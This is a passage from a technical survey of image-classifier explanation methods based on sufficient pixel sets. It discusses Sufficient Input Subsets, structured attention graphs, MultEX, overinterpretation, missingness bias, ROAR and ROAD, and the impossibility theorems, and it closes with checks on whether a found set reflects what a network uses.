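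The choice of seed had a larger effect on the bird photographs. With random seeds inside SAM segments, ROAD fell from 0.65, 0.63, 0.65 and 0.60 to 0.50, 0.49, 0.52 and 0.57 for the four networks, in the order of the earlier table. The first three of these lower values are also below those of integrated gradients alone. Much of the method's faithfulness on these images therefore seems to come from starting at pixels that already rank highly under integrated gradients. The published ablations do not measure what the Hessian adds, which would require keeping the same seeds and segments but filling each set with nearby pixels, or with the next pixels in the integrated gradients ranking.

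## Several sufficient sets in one image

Backward search on the five patches reached b, c and d, with a score of 0.9, only because it broke a tie by removing a first. If it had removed b first, it would have reached the set a, c and d, which has the same score. A user who sees only one of these sets can't tell that the other copy of the cue would have worked equally well. Several methods therefore search for more than one set of patches that preserves a prediction.

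### Sufficient, minimal and necessary sets

A set S is sufficient at a threshold τ if v(S) ≥ τ. A sufficient set is minimal if removing one or more of its features always takes the score below τ. A feature is necessary if the full image without it scores below τ. Checking this means scoring a nearly full image, whereas checking sufficiency means scoring a nearly empty one.

At a threshold of 0.9, six of the 32 subsets in the five-patch example are sufficient, and two of these are minimal: {a, c, d} and {b, c, d}. Patches c and d are each necessary, because removing either one from the full image lowers the score to 0.7. Patches a and b are interchangeable, so neither is necessary on its own, but removing both lowers the score to 0.4. The pair {a, b} is therefore a necessary set.

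*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proves that if adding features never undoes a classification, every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every necessary set. If they shared none, removing the necessary set would leave the sufficient set intact, and the classification would not change. A feature that is necessary on its own therefore belongs to every sufficient set. The same line of work defines a complete explanation, which *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes as a minimal set that is both sufficient and necessary. An image can have more than one such set. At 0.9, {a, c, d} and {b, c, d} both qualify.

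A heat map can't show these alternatives, because a classifier that adds 0.3 for each of a and b has the same Shapley values as this one, but its only minimal sufficient set at 0.9 is {a, b, c, d}. A greedy path can't include both sets, because each set on a path contains the one before it, and neither {a, c, d} nor {b, c, d} contains the other.

An image can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient sets. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) derives an upper bound from a theorem about families of sets in which none contains another. For n features, the bound is the number of ways to choose n/2 of them, with n/2 rounded down. A classifier that checks whether at least half of an all-green image is green reaches this bound. For 49 patches the bound is about 63 trillion, so every practical method returns only some of the sets.

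### The Sufficient Input Subsets procedure

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, select sets that have no features in common. Their procedure, Sufficient Input Subsets, replaces masked features with their average values in the data and works as follows:

1. Run backward greedy search from the full image until no features remain, and record the order in which it masks them.
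2. Start from the empty image and restore the features in reverse order until the score reaches τ. The restored features form one sufficient set.
3. Mask this set permanently and repeat the first two steps on the remaining features.
4. Stop when the remaining features together score below τ.

The first step continues even after the score falls below τ, because a network's score can fall and then rise again, and a smaller sufficient set may appear later on the path. Each set the procedure returns is minimal only in that dropping any single feature takes the score below τ. This holds because backward selection next dropped the feature whose removal lowered the score least, and the score still fell below τ. Dropping two features at once could still leave a sufficient set if they work against each other.

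In the five-patch example with a threshold of 0.9, suppose backward selection removes a, e, c, d and b in that order. Restoring b, d and c reaches the threshold, giving the set {b, c, d}. The remaining patches, a and e, score 0.7, which is below the threshold, so the procedure stops without reporting {a, c, d}. In general, if adding features never lowers the score and one feature is necessary, every sufficient set contains that feature, so the procedure can return only one of these sets. At a threshold of 0.6, no single patch is necessary, and the procedure returns both {b} and {a}.

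Carter and colleagues chose disjoint sets to keep the computation manageable and the list short. They show that the procedure finds every group when the groups are separate, each is just large enough to reach the threshold, and the output is the maximum of their scores. The five-patch rule is harder because its OR of a and b is nested inside an AND with c and d.

They also used the sets to compare two networks trained on handwritten digits. For images of the digit 4, the sets from a convolutional network were mostly connected strokes covering a small part of the digit, while those from a fully connected network were scattered over the whole digit. Although the two networks performed similarly, a set sufficient for one was typically insufficient for the other.

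For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, finding the first set alone would take about 1.26 billion forward passes. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) reduce the number of passes by ranking pixels by their gradients and masking them in batches. The sets they find often look meaningless to people.

### Structured attention graphs

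Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, allow the sets to overlap. They divide an image into a 7 by 7 grid and call a set sufficient if it preserves at least 90% of the probability that the network gives the predicted class on the full image. To find several such sets, they use beam search, which extends a fixed number w of candidate sets side by side:

1. Compute an ordinary heat map and start with its w highest-ranked patches as w separate sets.
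2. Extend each set by one patch, trying the 15 highest-ranked patches that it does not yet contain.
3. Run the network on all the extended sets and keep the w sets with the highest scores.
4. Repeat until the sets reach the threshold.

With w = 1, this is close to forward greedy search, which picks a and e and then has no basis for preferring c or d. With w = 7, the search keeps all seven pairs that include a or b, and at the next step it finds both {a, c, d} and {b, c, d}. A narrower beam may discard the pairs that lead to these sets, or keep e in a set that would be sufficient without it. The search may also never try a patch that the heat map ranks low.

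For the convolutional network VGG, beam search found a sufficient set of at most 10 patches in 80% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Choosing patches by Grad-CAM or by I-GOS, which optimizes a mask using integrated gradients, produced such a set for only about 50%.

The figures for the number of sets are less clear. Shitole and colleagues report these averages per image:

| Search | Sets with no shared patch | Sets sharing at most one patch |
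|---|---|---|
| All combinations of the 10 top patches | 1.56 | 3.16 |
| Beam search, w = 3 | 1.72 | 4.18 |
| Beam search, w = 15 | 1.87 | 4.51 |

They summarize this as about two separate explanations per image, or about five when the sets may share a patch. But in another of the paper's tables, the widest beam found only one separate set for 79% of the images and two for 15%. These percentages imply an average of around 1.2 and contradict the reported most common value of two. Chockler and colleagues later ran the method on a similar network, VGG19, and found a single separate set for 83% of about 3,900 images. This supports the percentages and the view that most images have only one separate set at this threshold.

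A structured attention graph displays up to three of the sets, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Below each set, the graph shows the smaller sets left by deleting one patch at a time, with the network's confidence in each. It doesn't extend sets whose confidence is below 40%. For {a, c, d}, the graph would show that deleting a lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.3, while deleting either c or d lowers it to 0.6. Patch a therefore appears most important in this set, although its occlusion score in the full image is zero.

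The graphs can also help explain errors. VGG classified a photograph of a seashore as a shopping cart because of a fence on the beach. VGG's confidence was above 83% with the fence and its reflection visible, and 52% with the fence alone.

In a user study, 60 engineering students each answered ten questions about which of two partly hidden versions of an image the network would classify with more confidence. Those who saw a structured attention graph averaged 8.6 correct answers, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS and 5.3 for Grad-CAM. Guessing would average 5. Another 40 students used graphs without either the smaller sets or a feature that highlighted the parts relevant to each answer, and they did significantly worse than those who used the complete graph.

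The result shows the graphs help people predict the effect of hiding patches, but the graphs display almost exactly this information. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) adds that the study used images with multiple explanations. The advantage may be smaller for images with only one sufficient set, or for other questions about a network.

### MultEX and the causal ranking

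Chockler and colleagues criticize structured attention graphs for using a fixed grid, which can cut across the regions that matter. They also object that a set can preserve 90% of the confidence in a class without making that class the network's first choice. Their own method, MultEX, works with pixels and calls a set sufficient only if the predicted class remains the most probable.

MultEX first ranks the pixels by causal responsibility, using the tool ReX from *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024). A pixel's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest set that contains the pixel, changes the classification when removed, and has no unneeded members. In the five-patch example at 0.9, c and d have a responsibility of 1, a and b have 1/2, and e has 0. Taking the patches in descending order of responsibility gives a minimal sufficient set. But ten interchangeable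 copies would each have a responsibility of 1/10, so credit dilution affects this ranking too.

Exact responsibility takes too much computation, so ReX approximates it. It divides the image into four random superpixels, tests all combinations of them, and subdivides those that preserve the classification. It repeats this with new random divisions, 20 times by default, and combines the results into a map.

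MultEX finds several sets by placing a circular "searchlight" at a random position and showing the network only the pixels inside it. If the classification is wrong, MultEX enlarges the circle, and if that fails, it moves the circle towards pixels with higher responsibility. Once the classification is right, MultEX rebuilds the set from the most responsible pixels in the circle, which leaves out unneeded ones. After many such searches, it keeps a group of sets that overlap no more than the user allows.

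In one example, a ResNet50 network classified a picture of a tennis player as "racket". Two of the sets contained part of the racket, but a third contained part of the player's shorts and received slightly higher confidence. An explanation that showed only one of the sets on the racket would have hidden this problem.

Chockler and colleagues compared the two methods on about 3,900 ImageNet photographs, counting only sets with no overlap. The following shares of images with more than one set come from their published counts:

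| Network | Structured attention graphs, 90% of confidence | MultEX, 90% of confidence | MultEX, same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 30% | 48% | 92% |
| ViT-B/32 | 10% | 5% | 31% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 28% | 13% | 98% |

The paper claims that MultEX consistently finds more sets, but at the 90% threshold this holds only for ResNet50. For ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, Chockler and colleagues say the methods perform about equally once sets that favour a different class are excluded. MultEX's sets are smaller, covering about 8% of the image on average, compared with 14%. However, it has more trouble finding sets made of distant parts, because a circle must cover all parts of a set at once.

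### What the number of sets shows about redundancy

The last column of the table shows how strongly the count depends on the threshold. For ConvNeXt-Large, the share of images with several separate sets rises from 13% to 98% when the sets only need to preserve the top class. A small region is usually enough for this network to choose the right class, but not to be confident in it. A higher threshold doesn't always reduce the count, however, as the five patches show:

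| Threshold | Minimal sufficient sets | Most sets without a shared patch | Necessary patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | {a}, {b}, {c, d} | 3 | none |
| 0.6 | {a}, {b} | 2 | none |
| 0.7 | {a, e}, {b, e}, {a, c, d}, {b, c, d} | 2 | none |
| 0.9 | {a, c, d}, {b, c, d} | 1 | c, d |
| 1.0 | {a, c, d, e}, {b, c, d, e} | 1 | c, d, e |

Patch size also affects the number of sets. If a and b formed one larger patch, only one minimal set would remain at 0.9. Dividing a patch into smaller ones adds sets if the pieces are interchangeable, but not if the network needs all of them. Beam width had a smaller effect in experiments by Shitole and colleagues, where widening the beam from 3 to 15 added about 0.15 separate sets per image and increased the search time from 11 to 28 seconds. Any such count includes only the sets the search found.

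Two separate sufficient sets establish redundancy on the probability scale. If the full image has a probability of 0.95 and each set alone preserves at least 90% of it, their probabilities sum to at least 1.71, but the probability with both sets visible can't exceed 1. As long as the empty image scores close to zero, the two sets together therefore raise the probability by less than the sum of their separate increases.

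Several sufficient sets in one image mean that the image contains more evidence than the decision requires. The sets do not necessarily show the same cue, because parts can look redundant in a confident network's probabilities even when their effects on the logit add up. Comparing logits can show whether the parts also act as substitutes in the network.

Counting overlapping sets can exaggerate redundancy. If a network needs one patch from each of three groups of four interchangeable patches, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 minimal sufficient sets, but at most four of them are pairwise disjoint. Counting only disjoint sets can understate redundancy, because if one patch is necessary, every sufficient set contains it and the count is one, however many substitutes the other patches have.

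### Combining many parts or accepting any of several

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) use sufficient sets to compare architectures in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*. They call a network compositional if it builds its confidence from many parts of the image and loses only a little confidence when one is missing. They call it disjunctive if any of several small combinations of parts is enough for high confidence.

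To tell these apart, they found sufficient sets by beam search with w = 5 on a 7 by 7 grid, with blur as the removal. They then deleted patches from each set and counted the smaller sets that still preserved at least half of the full image's confidence. If a network needs all three patches of a set, this count is zero. If each patch contributes a third of the confidence, the three pairs count, because each preserves two thirds. The averages for the first 5,000 validation images of ImageNet include these:

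| Network | Type | Sufficient sets | Patches per set | Smaller sets with at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | older convolutional | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | older convolutional | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | convolutional, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional, modern design | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
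| DeiT-S distilled | transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| LeViT-256 | transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt and ordinary transformers are more compositional, while traditional convolutional networks and distilled transformers are more disjunctive. The last column of the table clearly supports the conclusion about ConvNeXt and ordinary transformers. The evidence that the older convolutional networks are disjunctive is weaker, since VGG19 and ResNet50 have the fewest sufficient sets in the table, and their sets are not especially small. The newly trained ResNet and the distilled transformers better fit the disjunctive pattern of many small sets.

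The number of possible subsets doubles with each additional patch, so the larger sets of Swin-T and DeiT-S inflate their counts. Average set size can't explain the result for ConvNeXt-T, though. Its sets are about as large as those of ResNet50-C2, but they contain more than nine times as many subsets that preserve half the confidence.

To find the cause, Jiang and colleagues retrained variants of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T. Reducing the area over which each layer combines information lowered the last count by about 40%, to 3,090 and 4,276. Replacing layer normalization with batch normalization then lowered it by almost another 80%, to 673 and 943. Batch normalization rescales each channel of a network's internal activations separately, while layer normalization rescales the channels together. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalization lets a few strong channels dominate the prediction,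 and they found this pattern in the activations. The retrained networks' accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point, so networks that perform almost equally well can combine evidence very differently.

The count differed much more between architectures than between training runs with different random seeds. Across three runs, it averaged 3,731 for DeiT-S and 432 for its distilled version, with standard deviations of 1,257 and 65.

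Hiding patches with grey instead of blur reduced the count from 7,268 to 1,374 for Swin-T and from 5,360 to 769 for ConvNeXt-T, but only from 297 to 234 for ResNet50. Swin-T's count fell from 24 times ResNet50's to about six times. The average sufficient set shrank from 8.0 to 7.0 patches for Swin-T and grew from 7.3 to 7.7 for ResNet50, so ResNet50 now had the larger sets. The finding that transformers need larger sets therefore depends on how one hides the rest of the image.

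### Minimal pixel sets in fifteen networks

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, made a similar comparison at the level of pixels. They ran ReX on 1,000 ImageNet images with 15 networks from five families. For each image, they added pixels in order of responsibility until the network returned its original top class. The resulting sets are only approximately minimal. Their average sizes, as a share of the image, were:

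| Family | Smallest and largest average among its three networks |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 5.0% to 8.1% |
| EVA (large vision transformers) | 5.4% to 7.0% |
| ViT | 9.9% to 15.6% |
| ResNet152 | 13.4% to 14.4% |
| Inception | 23.0% to 25.0% |

Kelly and colleagues suggest that the very small sets may indicate overfitting. They also suggest that the networks may instead differ in how well they handle masked images. ReX replaces the removed pixels with a constant, and a network disturbed by this fill needs more of the original image to recover its prediction. An experiment with a single fill can't separate the two explanations.

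The sets ReX found for wrong predictions were larger than those for correct ones by about 2.6% of the image area, but Carter and colleagues' study of overinterpretation reports that misclassifications often rely on smaller sets. Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence, whereas ReX requires only the same top class, and the two studies used different networks. Set size is therefore not yet a reliable sign that a prediction is wrong.

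The sets also overlapped little between networks. Kelly and colleagues measured this with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the total size of both sets. They compared the most accurate network from each family, and the average coefficient for each pair was between 0.14 and 0.30, where 1 would mean identical sets. Differences in size account for part of this. If a set covering 5% of an image lay entirely inside one covering 22%, the coefficient would be only about 0.37. But size doesn't explain all of it, because EVA and ConvNeXt have sets of similar size and their coefficient was 0.29.

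ReX compared only one set per network, so low overlap doesn't establish that two networks rely on different evidence. If either of two regions is enough for both networks, the search may return a different one for each. Testing each network on the other's set would settle this. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test with heat maps. They revealed pixels to one network in the order given by another's map and measured the area under the insertion curve, relative to the confidence on the full image. ConvNeXt-T reached 0.82 with the map from VGG19, while VGG19 reached 0.65 with the map from ConvNeXt-T. The regions that VGG19 relies on are thus largely enough for ConvNeXt-T, but ConvNeXt-T can also use evidence that works less well for VGG19.

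## Whether a found set shows what the network uses

A sufficient set such as {a, c, d} records how a network responds to one masked image. Developers usually want to conclude more from it, namely that the network relied on those patches when it classified the original photograph. This conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The network gives the same prediction when only the set is visible.
2. The masked image is a fair test, so the output reflects the content of the kept pixels and not the fill or the outline of the mask.
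3. The network treats the set in the same way when the rest of the image is visible.

A single forward pass tests the first premise. The third can fail even when the first two hold. Suppose a classifier recognizes boats by the hull and uses the water only when no hull is visible. If h and w are 1 when the hull and the water are visible and 0 otherwise, the score is h + (1 − h)w. The water alone is then a sufficient set, although the classifier does not use it in the full photograph. Multiplying out gives h + w − hw, which is also the score of a classifier that checks for water first and uses the hull only when no water is visible. The two classifiers return the same output for every mask, so no search over subsets can tell them apart, and doing so would require measurements inside the network.

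### The overinterpretation study

Sufficient sets often look like noise. In a study published in 2021, Carter and colleagues use the word overinterpretation for a classifier that finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. For each image they ran backward selection, kept the 5% of pixels that the search removed last (about 51 of 1,024), and set the rest to the average colour of the dataset. For ImageNet they kept 10% and used their faster, gradient-based search. They then tested the original network on the remaining pixels, and also trained new networks on nothing but such remnants. The accuracies for two of the networks were:

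| Pixels kept | Original network | New networks trained on such pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10: all | 95.2% | – |
| selected 5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| random 5% | 10.1% | 51.3% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet: all | 77.2% | – |
| selected 10% | 73.9% | 71.4% |
| random 10% | 0.8% | 64.5% |

Four volunteers classified 100 of the masked CIFAR-10 images. They were right 19% of the time when shown 5% of the pixels, 40% when shown 30%, and 68% when shown half. Guessing would give 10%, and people reach about 94% on the full images.

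The first premise holds here for the top class, but less well for the rest of the output. When Inception v3 received only the selected pixels, its top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five most probable classes, fell from 93.5% to 83.4%. On CIFAR-10, all three networks were on average slightly more confident with 95% of the pixels hidden than on the full image.

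Averaging the logits of five ResNet18 networks raised accuracy to 96.1% and made the sufficient sets larger. Carter and colleagues suggest that each network relies on different signals, so the averaged prediction depends on several signals at once. Randomly hiding a fifth of the pixels in both training and testing also produced larger sets. It lowered ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary images by one percentage point but raised its accuracy on corrupted images from 75% to 80%. Carter and colleagues count larger sets as an improvement because people recognize more in them.

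### Real signals or misleading masks

Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels carry real statistical signals, which the networks exploit even though people can't see them. They reject the alternative explanation that the search found masks that act like adversarial inputs, which are inputs optimized until the network gives a desired output. Their reason is that an adversarial attack changes pixels, whereas the kept pixels retain their original values. But there are about 6 × 10^86 ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, so a search could find a choice that happens to work without changing any values. The larger sets from averaging fit both explanations, since a misleading mask would have to mislead five networks at once.

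Their main evidence for real signals is that new networks can learn from the selected pixels and classify unseen test images. However, the selection itself carries information. For every image, including the test images, the search keeps the pixels that best support the original network's prediction, so a new network may learn to read that prediction from the choice of pixels. The accuracies fit this explanation:

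| Network that selected the pixels | Its accuracy on full images | New network | Accuracy of the new network on the selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | ResNet18 | 92.5% |
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | VGG16 | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | ResNet20 | 94.9% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | VGG16 | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | ResNet20 | 92.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | ResNet18 | 92.6% |

ResNet20 normally reaches 92.5% accuracy, but it gains more than two points when it sees only the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 selected. Hiding pixels can't add information about the class, so the gain probably comes from ResNet18's selection. Carter and colleagues deliberately ran the search on the predicted class rather than the true one, so the selection can still carry information about ResNet18's predictions, though not about the true labels of images it misclassified.

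The random subsets give clearer evidence that scattered pixels are informative. New networks trained on a random 10% of ImageNet pixels reached 64.5% accuracy, seven points below those trained on selected pixels, and their top-5 accuracy was slightly higher (85.4% against 83.7%). The original network scored below 1% on such images, mostly because it had not been trained on images with so many missing pixels.

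The selected sets also transferred poorly. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data from different starting weights, classified only 25.8% of the first one's remnants correctly. This could mean that the two networks rely on different signals, as often happens when features are strongly dependent, or that the masks exploit peculiarities of the first network.

Some individual sets suggest a real cue, such as bamboo for "giant panda" or the rim of the plate for "pizza". The claim that ImageNet networks rely heavily on backgrounds has weaker support. Carter and colleagues base it on sets that cluster along the image borders, but their gradient-based search also favoured the borders on CIFAR-10, where the slower search gave a different pattern for the same network. In ResNet20, even the slower search put many pixels along the bottom edge, and most of these moved towards the centre when ties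 were broken at random. The study therefore establishes that networks can make confident predictions from pixels that people can't interpret, but not that the same pixels determine the prediction for an ordinary photograph.

### How the fill and the mask's shape change the output

The second premise fails when the network responds to the mask itself. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting distortion missingness bias. They removed 16-by-16-pixel patches from ImageNet photographs, painting them black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and dropping the corresponding tokens for a small vision transformer.

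When half of the patches were black, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which look like a grid of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least conspicuous patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the visible content. The transformer usually kept its prediction or moved to a related class.

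Changing the fill colour did not solve the problem. The average colour, a random colour and random noise gave similar results. Blur reduced the bias, but the content of fully blurred images was often still recognizable. The fill colour also affected explanations by LIME, a method that fits a linear model to the outputs on randomly masked images. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches. For ResNet-50, the rankings for two colours agreed little more than random rankings would.

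Even a small error in the fill can make an attribution method fail. Zhang and colleagues tested occlusion and integrated gradients on their hand-built colour counter, where the background is a nearly black grey (20 in each colour channel). Both methods passed a test against the correct attribution when the fill was this grey, but failed it when the fill was pure black.

In one experiment, Jain and colleagues used a method close to set search. For each image, it optimizes a 14 by 14 mask to suppress the class while hiding as little as possible. When they blacked out the highest-ranked patches, ResNet-50's prediction changed no faster than when they blacked out random ones. Almost any black patches changed the prediction, so the test could not separate good masks from bad ones and does not prove that these masks were wrong.

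An insertion search has the opposite problem, because it must find patches that restore the correct class despite the fill. It may therefore pick a patch for breaking up a misleading outline rather than for what the patch shows.

Dropping tokens avoids the need for a fill. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends it for this reason and states that it causes no missingness bias. The best evidence for this comes from tests by Jain and colleagues, in which transformers trained with half of their tokens missing behaved almost like ordinary ones, whereas the same kind of training changed ResNet-50's behaviour considerably. But the remaining tokens keep their position codes, so the network still receives information about the mask's shape. The tests also removed patches at random or by visual prominence, so a search over thousands of masks could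 still find unusual ones to which the transformer responds strangely.

### Remove and retrain

Retraining makes masked images familiar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, built a test on this idea called ROAR, short for remove and retrain:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method under test.
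2. Replace a share of the top-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

Removing the pixels that a good ranking places highest should make accuracy fall quickly. When Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels at random, a retrained ResNet-50 still reached 63.5% on ImageNet, compared with 76.7% on intact images. Without retraining, accuracy was 0.5%. Most of that drop therefore comes from the images being unfamiliar to the network, not from lost information. In the same test, rankings from gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking.

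Redundant cues make this result hard to interpret. If a car's front and rear wheels both help identify it, a network retrained on images without the front wheels can learn to use the rear ones. Accuracy then stays the same, just as it would if the attribution had ranked an irrelevant patch of sky first. Zhou and colleagues object that a correct attribution fails ROAR in such cases.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until the last copy of a redundant feature is removed. They expect a sharp drop at that point to reveal the redundant group. This works if the ranking lists the copies close together, but a copy that the original network ignores may rank near the bottom. Accuracy then drops so late that the ranking looks poor.

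Neighbouring pixels in photographs are near-copies of each other, so the problem affects almost every image. In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that removing pixels in the order ranked by integrated gradients, or by either of two similar methods, left accuracy at its original level until 70% of the pixels were gone. Methods with smooth maps did much better, and smoothing another method's map made it perform as well as the best. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version presented in 2026, likewise reports that ROAR persistently favours blurry maps. A plausible reason is that ranking pixels by a blurry map removes whole neighbourhoods, leaving no near-copy of a removed pixel.

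ROAD, which Mehrotra and colleagues used to test H-Sets, is a successor to ROAR that skips retraining. It fills in the removed pixels with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels, which makes the outline of the mask harder to detect. However, if the removed pixels are scattered, this largely restores them. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds that ROAD, like ROAR, gives better scores to blurry maps.

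### Judging a search by the curve it maximizes

The insertion curve plots the same v(S) that forward greedy search maximizes. A large area under the curve therefore shows that the search found subsets with high v(S), but it is not independent evidence that the network relied on the selected patches.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the output for each masked image is an independent random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the picture. A random order of 196 patches has an expected insertion area of 0.5. Greedy search takes the highest of 196 random numbers in the first step, the highest of 195 in the second, and so on, so its expected area is about 0.98. The curve looks excellent even though the patches explain nothing. Real outputs are not pure noise, but whatever part of v(S) comes from the mask also increases the area that a search finds.

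The deletion curve is a partly independent test of an insertion search because it uses masks that the search did not optimize, but it still depends on the same network and often on the same fill. A better check is to repeat the insertion test with a fill that the search did not use. The pointing game avoids the circularity because the correct quarter of the grid is known in advance.

Zhang and colleagues measured how far such curves can be trusted. Because they set their network's weights by hand, they could rank attribution methods by agreement with the true attribution and compare this with the rankings from insertion and deletion. They also built a second version of the network that reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. The rank correlations with the true ranking were:

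| Test | Predictable network | Network that reacts to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |

Insertion was a mediocre guide in the predictable network and useless in the other.

Their benchmark also includes a method that optimizes a mask over the input. Its masks included most of the pixels that supported the class, but also many that did not. Set search could have the same problem, though this method produces smooth masks by design, and smoothness alone would add irrelevant pixels near the edges.

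For trained networks, Zhou and colleagues alter labels and images in a way that provides a known region rather than a known attribution. They propose scoring a selected set by its precision, the share of its pixels that lie in the region, and its recall, the share of the region that it covers. Precision is more useful for a minimal sufficient set. A correct set can have low recall if part of the region is enough for the network, and selecting the whole image would give perfect recall.

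Newer benchmarks provide only part of what is needed to evaluate set search. In 2025, Krell and colleagues built artificial climate maps with a correct score for every cell, but the target is additive, so the maps can't be used to test whether a search finds synergy. Clark and colleagues' 2026 watermark experiments control which cue indicates the class, but not which cue a network learns to use.

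### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study what a user can infer from an attribution about how changing one feature affects the output. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the network is a sum of one-variable functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

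The theorem concerns changes to feature j within a distance δ of its actual value, and has two assumptions:

- The feature can vary over this range and somewhat beyond it, and the baseline includes values outside the range.
- The class of possible networks is rich enough to combine the behaviours in question inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this if the behaviours are themselves piecewise linear.

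Now take two candidate behaviours within the range, such as "the output rises" and "the output stays constant", and any rule that decides between them from the attribution alone. Let specificity be the rule's lowest probability, over all networks with the first behaviour, of answering correctly, and let sensitivity be the same for the second. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip also achieves 1, so in the worst case the attribution doesn't help.

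The proof constructs a network with any chosen local behaviour and any chosen score. For one feature with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). The function f(x) = |x − 0.5| − 0.5 is 0 at both points, so its score is 0, although its slope at x = 1 is 1. A function that is 0 everywhere gets the same score, so a score of 0 doesn't show that the output is insensitive to the feature.

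Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case result doesn't mean that attributions fail for typical networks. On three image datasets, they changed individual pixels by up to 10% of their range and tried to predict the effect from the attributions. Predictions from integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing, but so were those from gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover.

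The theorem does not directly apply to methods that return only a set, because a set contains no scores that add up to the output. It does not directly apply to Greedy PIG either, because its scores don't add up to the output. Using larger features does not by itself avoid the theorem, since Bilodeau and colleagues extend it to groups of features, and Shapley values of patches are still complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues also caution that nobody has established mathematically when mask-based methods, including RISE and structured attention graphs, are reliable.

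A similar limit applies to any search over masks. The subset scores give the network's output on at most 2^n masked images, and two networks can give the same output on all of them but respond differently when a patch becomes slightly darker. A found set therefore can't show how the network responds to small changes. However, the score v(S) directly measures how the network responds when patches are hidden.

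Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach in general, stating the question precisely and then running the network on the relevant inputs. The number of trials needed rises steeply with the number of features. If the output never changes faster than the input, their formula requires five random trials to detect with over 90% probability whether changing one pixel by 5% can change the output by 1%. For ten pixels together, they give a figure of roughly 20,000.

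### Checks on a found set

No single test establishes all three premises, but several inexpensive ones can expose a set that doesn't support the conclusion:

| Check | Result that counts against the set |
|---|---|
| Hide the rest of the image in several ways | The prediction survives only with the fill used in the search |
| Apply the same mask to unrelated images | The class appears there too |
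| Remove the set and its suspected duplicates from the full image | The output hardly changes |
| Search forward and backward | The two sets differ, and exchanging their members changes the score |
| Compare with random sets of the same size | Random sets preserve the prediction about as often |
| Test retrained networks | The set works for only one of them |

A test that changes the fill must also score the empty image, in which the fill replaces everything. If a fully blurred photograph already gets the label "duck", a set that keeps this label under blur doesn't show that the network uses the set. Generative fills can likewise restore the object from its surroundings. Applying the mask to unrelated images tests the effect of its shape alone. If a mask from a crossword photograph also makes the network label pictures of dogs as crosswords, the mask's outline is enough to produce the class.

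Removing features one at a time misses duplicates such as a and b, so it also helps to remove them together. To find duplicates in a photograph, one can hide the first set and search again, as the Sufficient Input Subsets procedure does. If the output stays high with both sets hidden, neither is necessary, and the network has further evidence elsewhere in the photograph.

A disagreement between search directions is harmless if the sets differ only in which duplicate they contain, such as a or b, but it counts as a failure if one search has missed a synergy, as forward search does with c and d.

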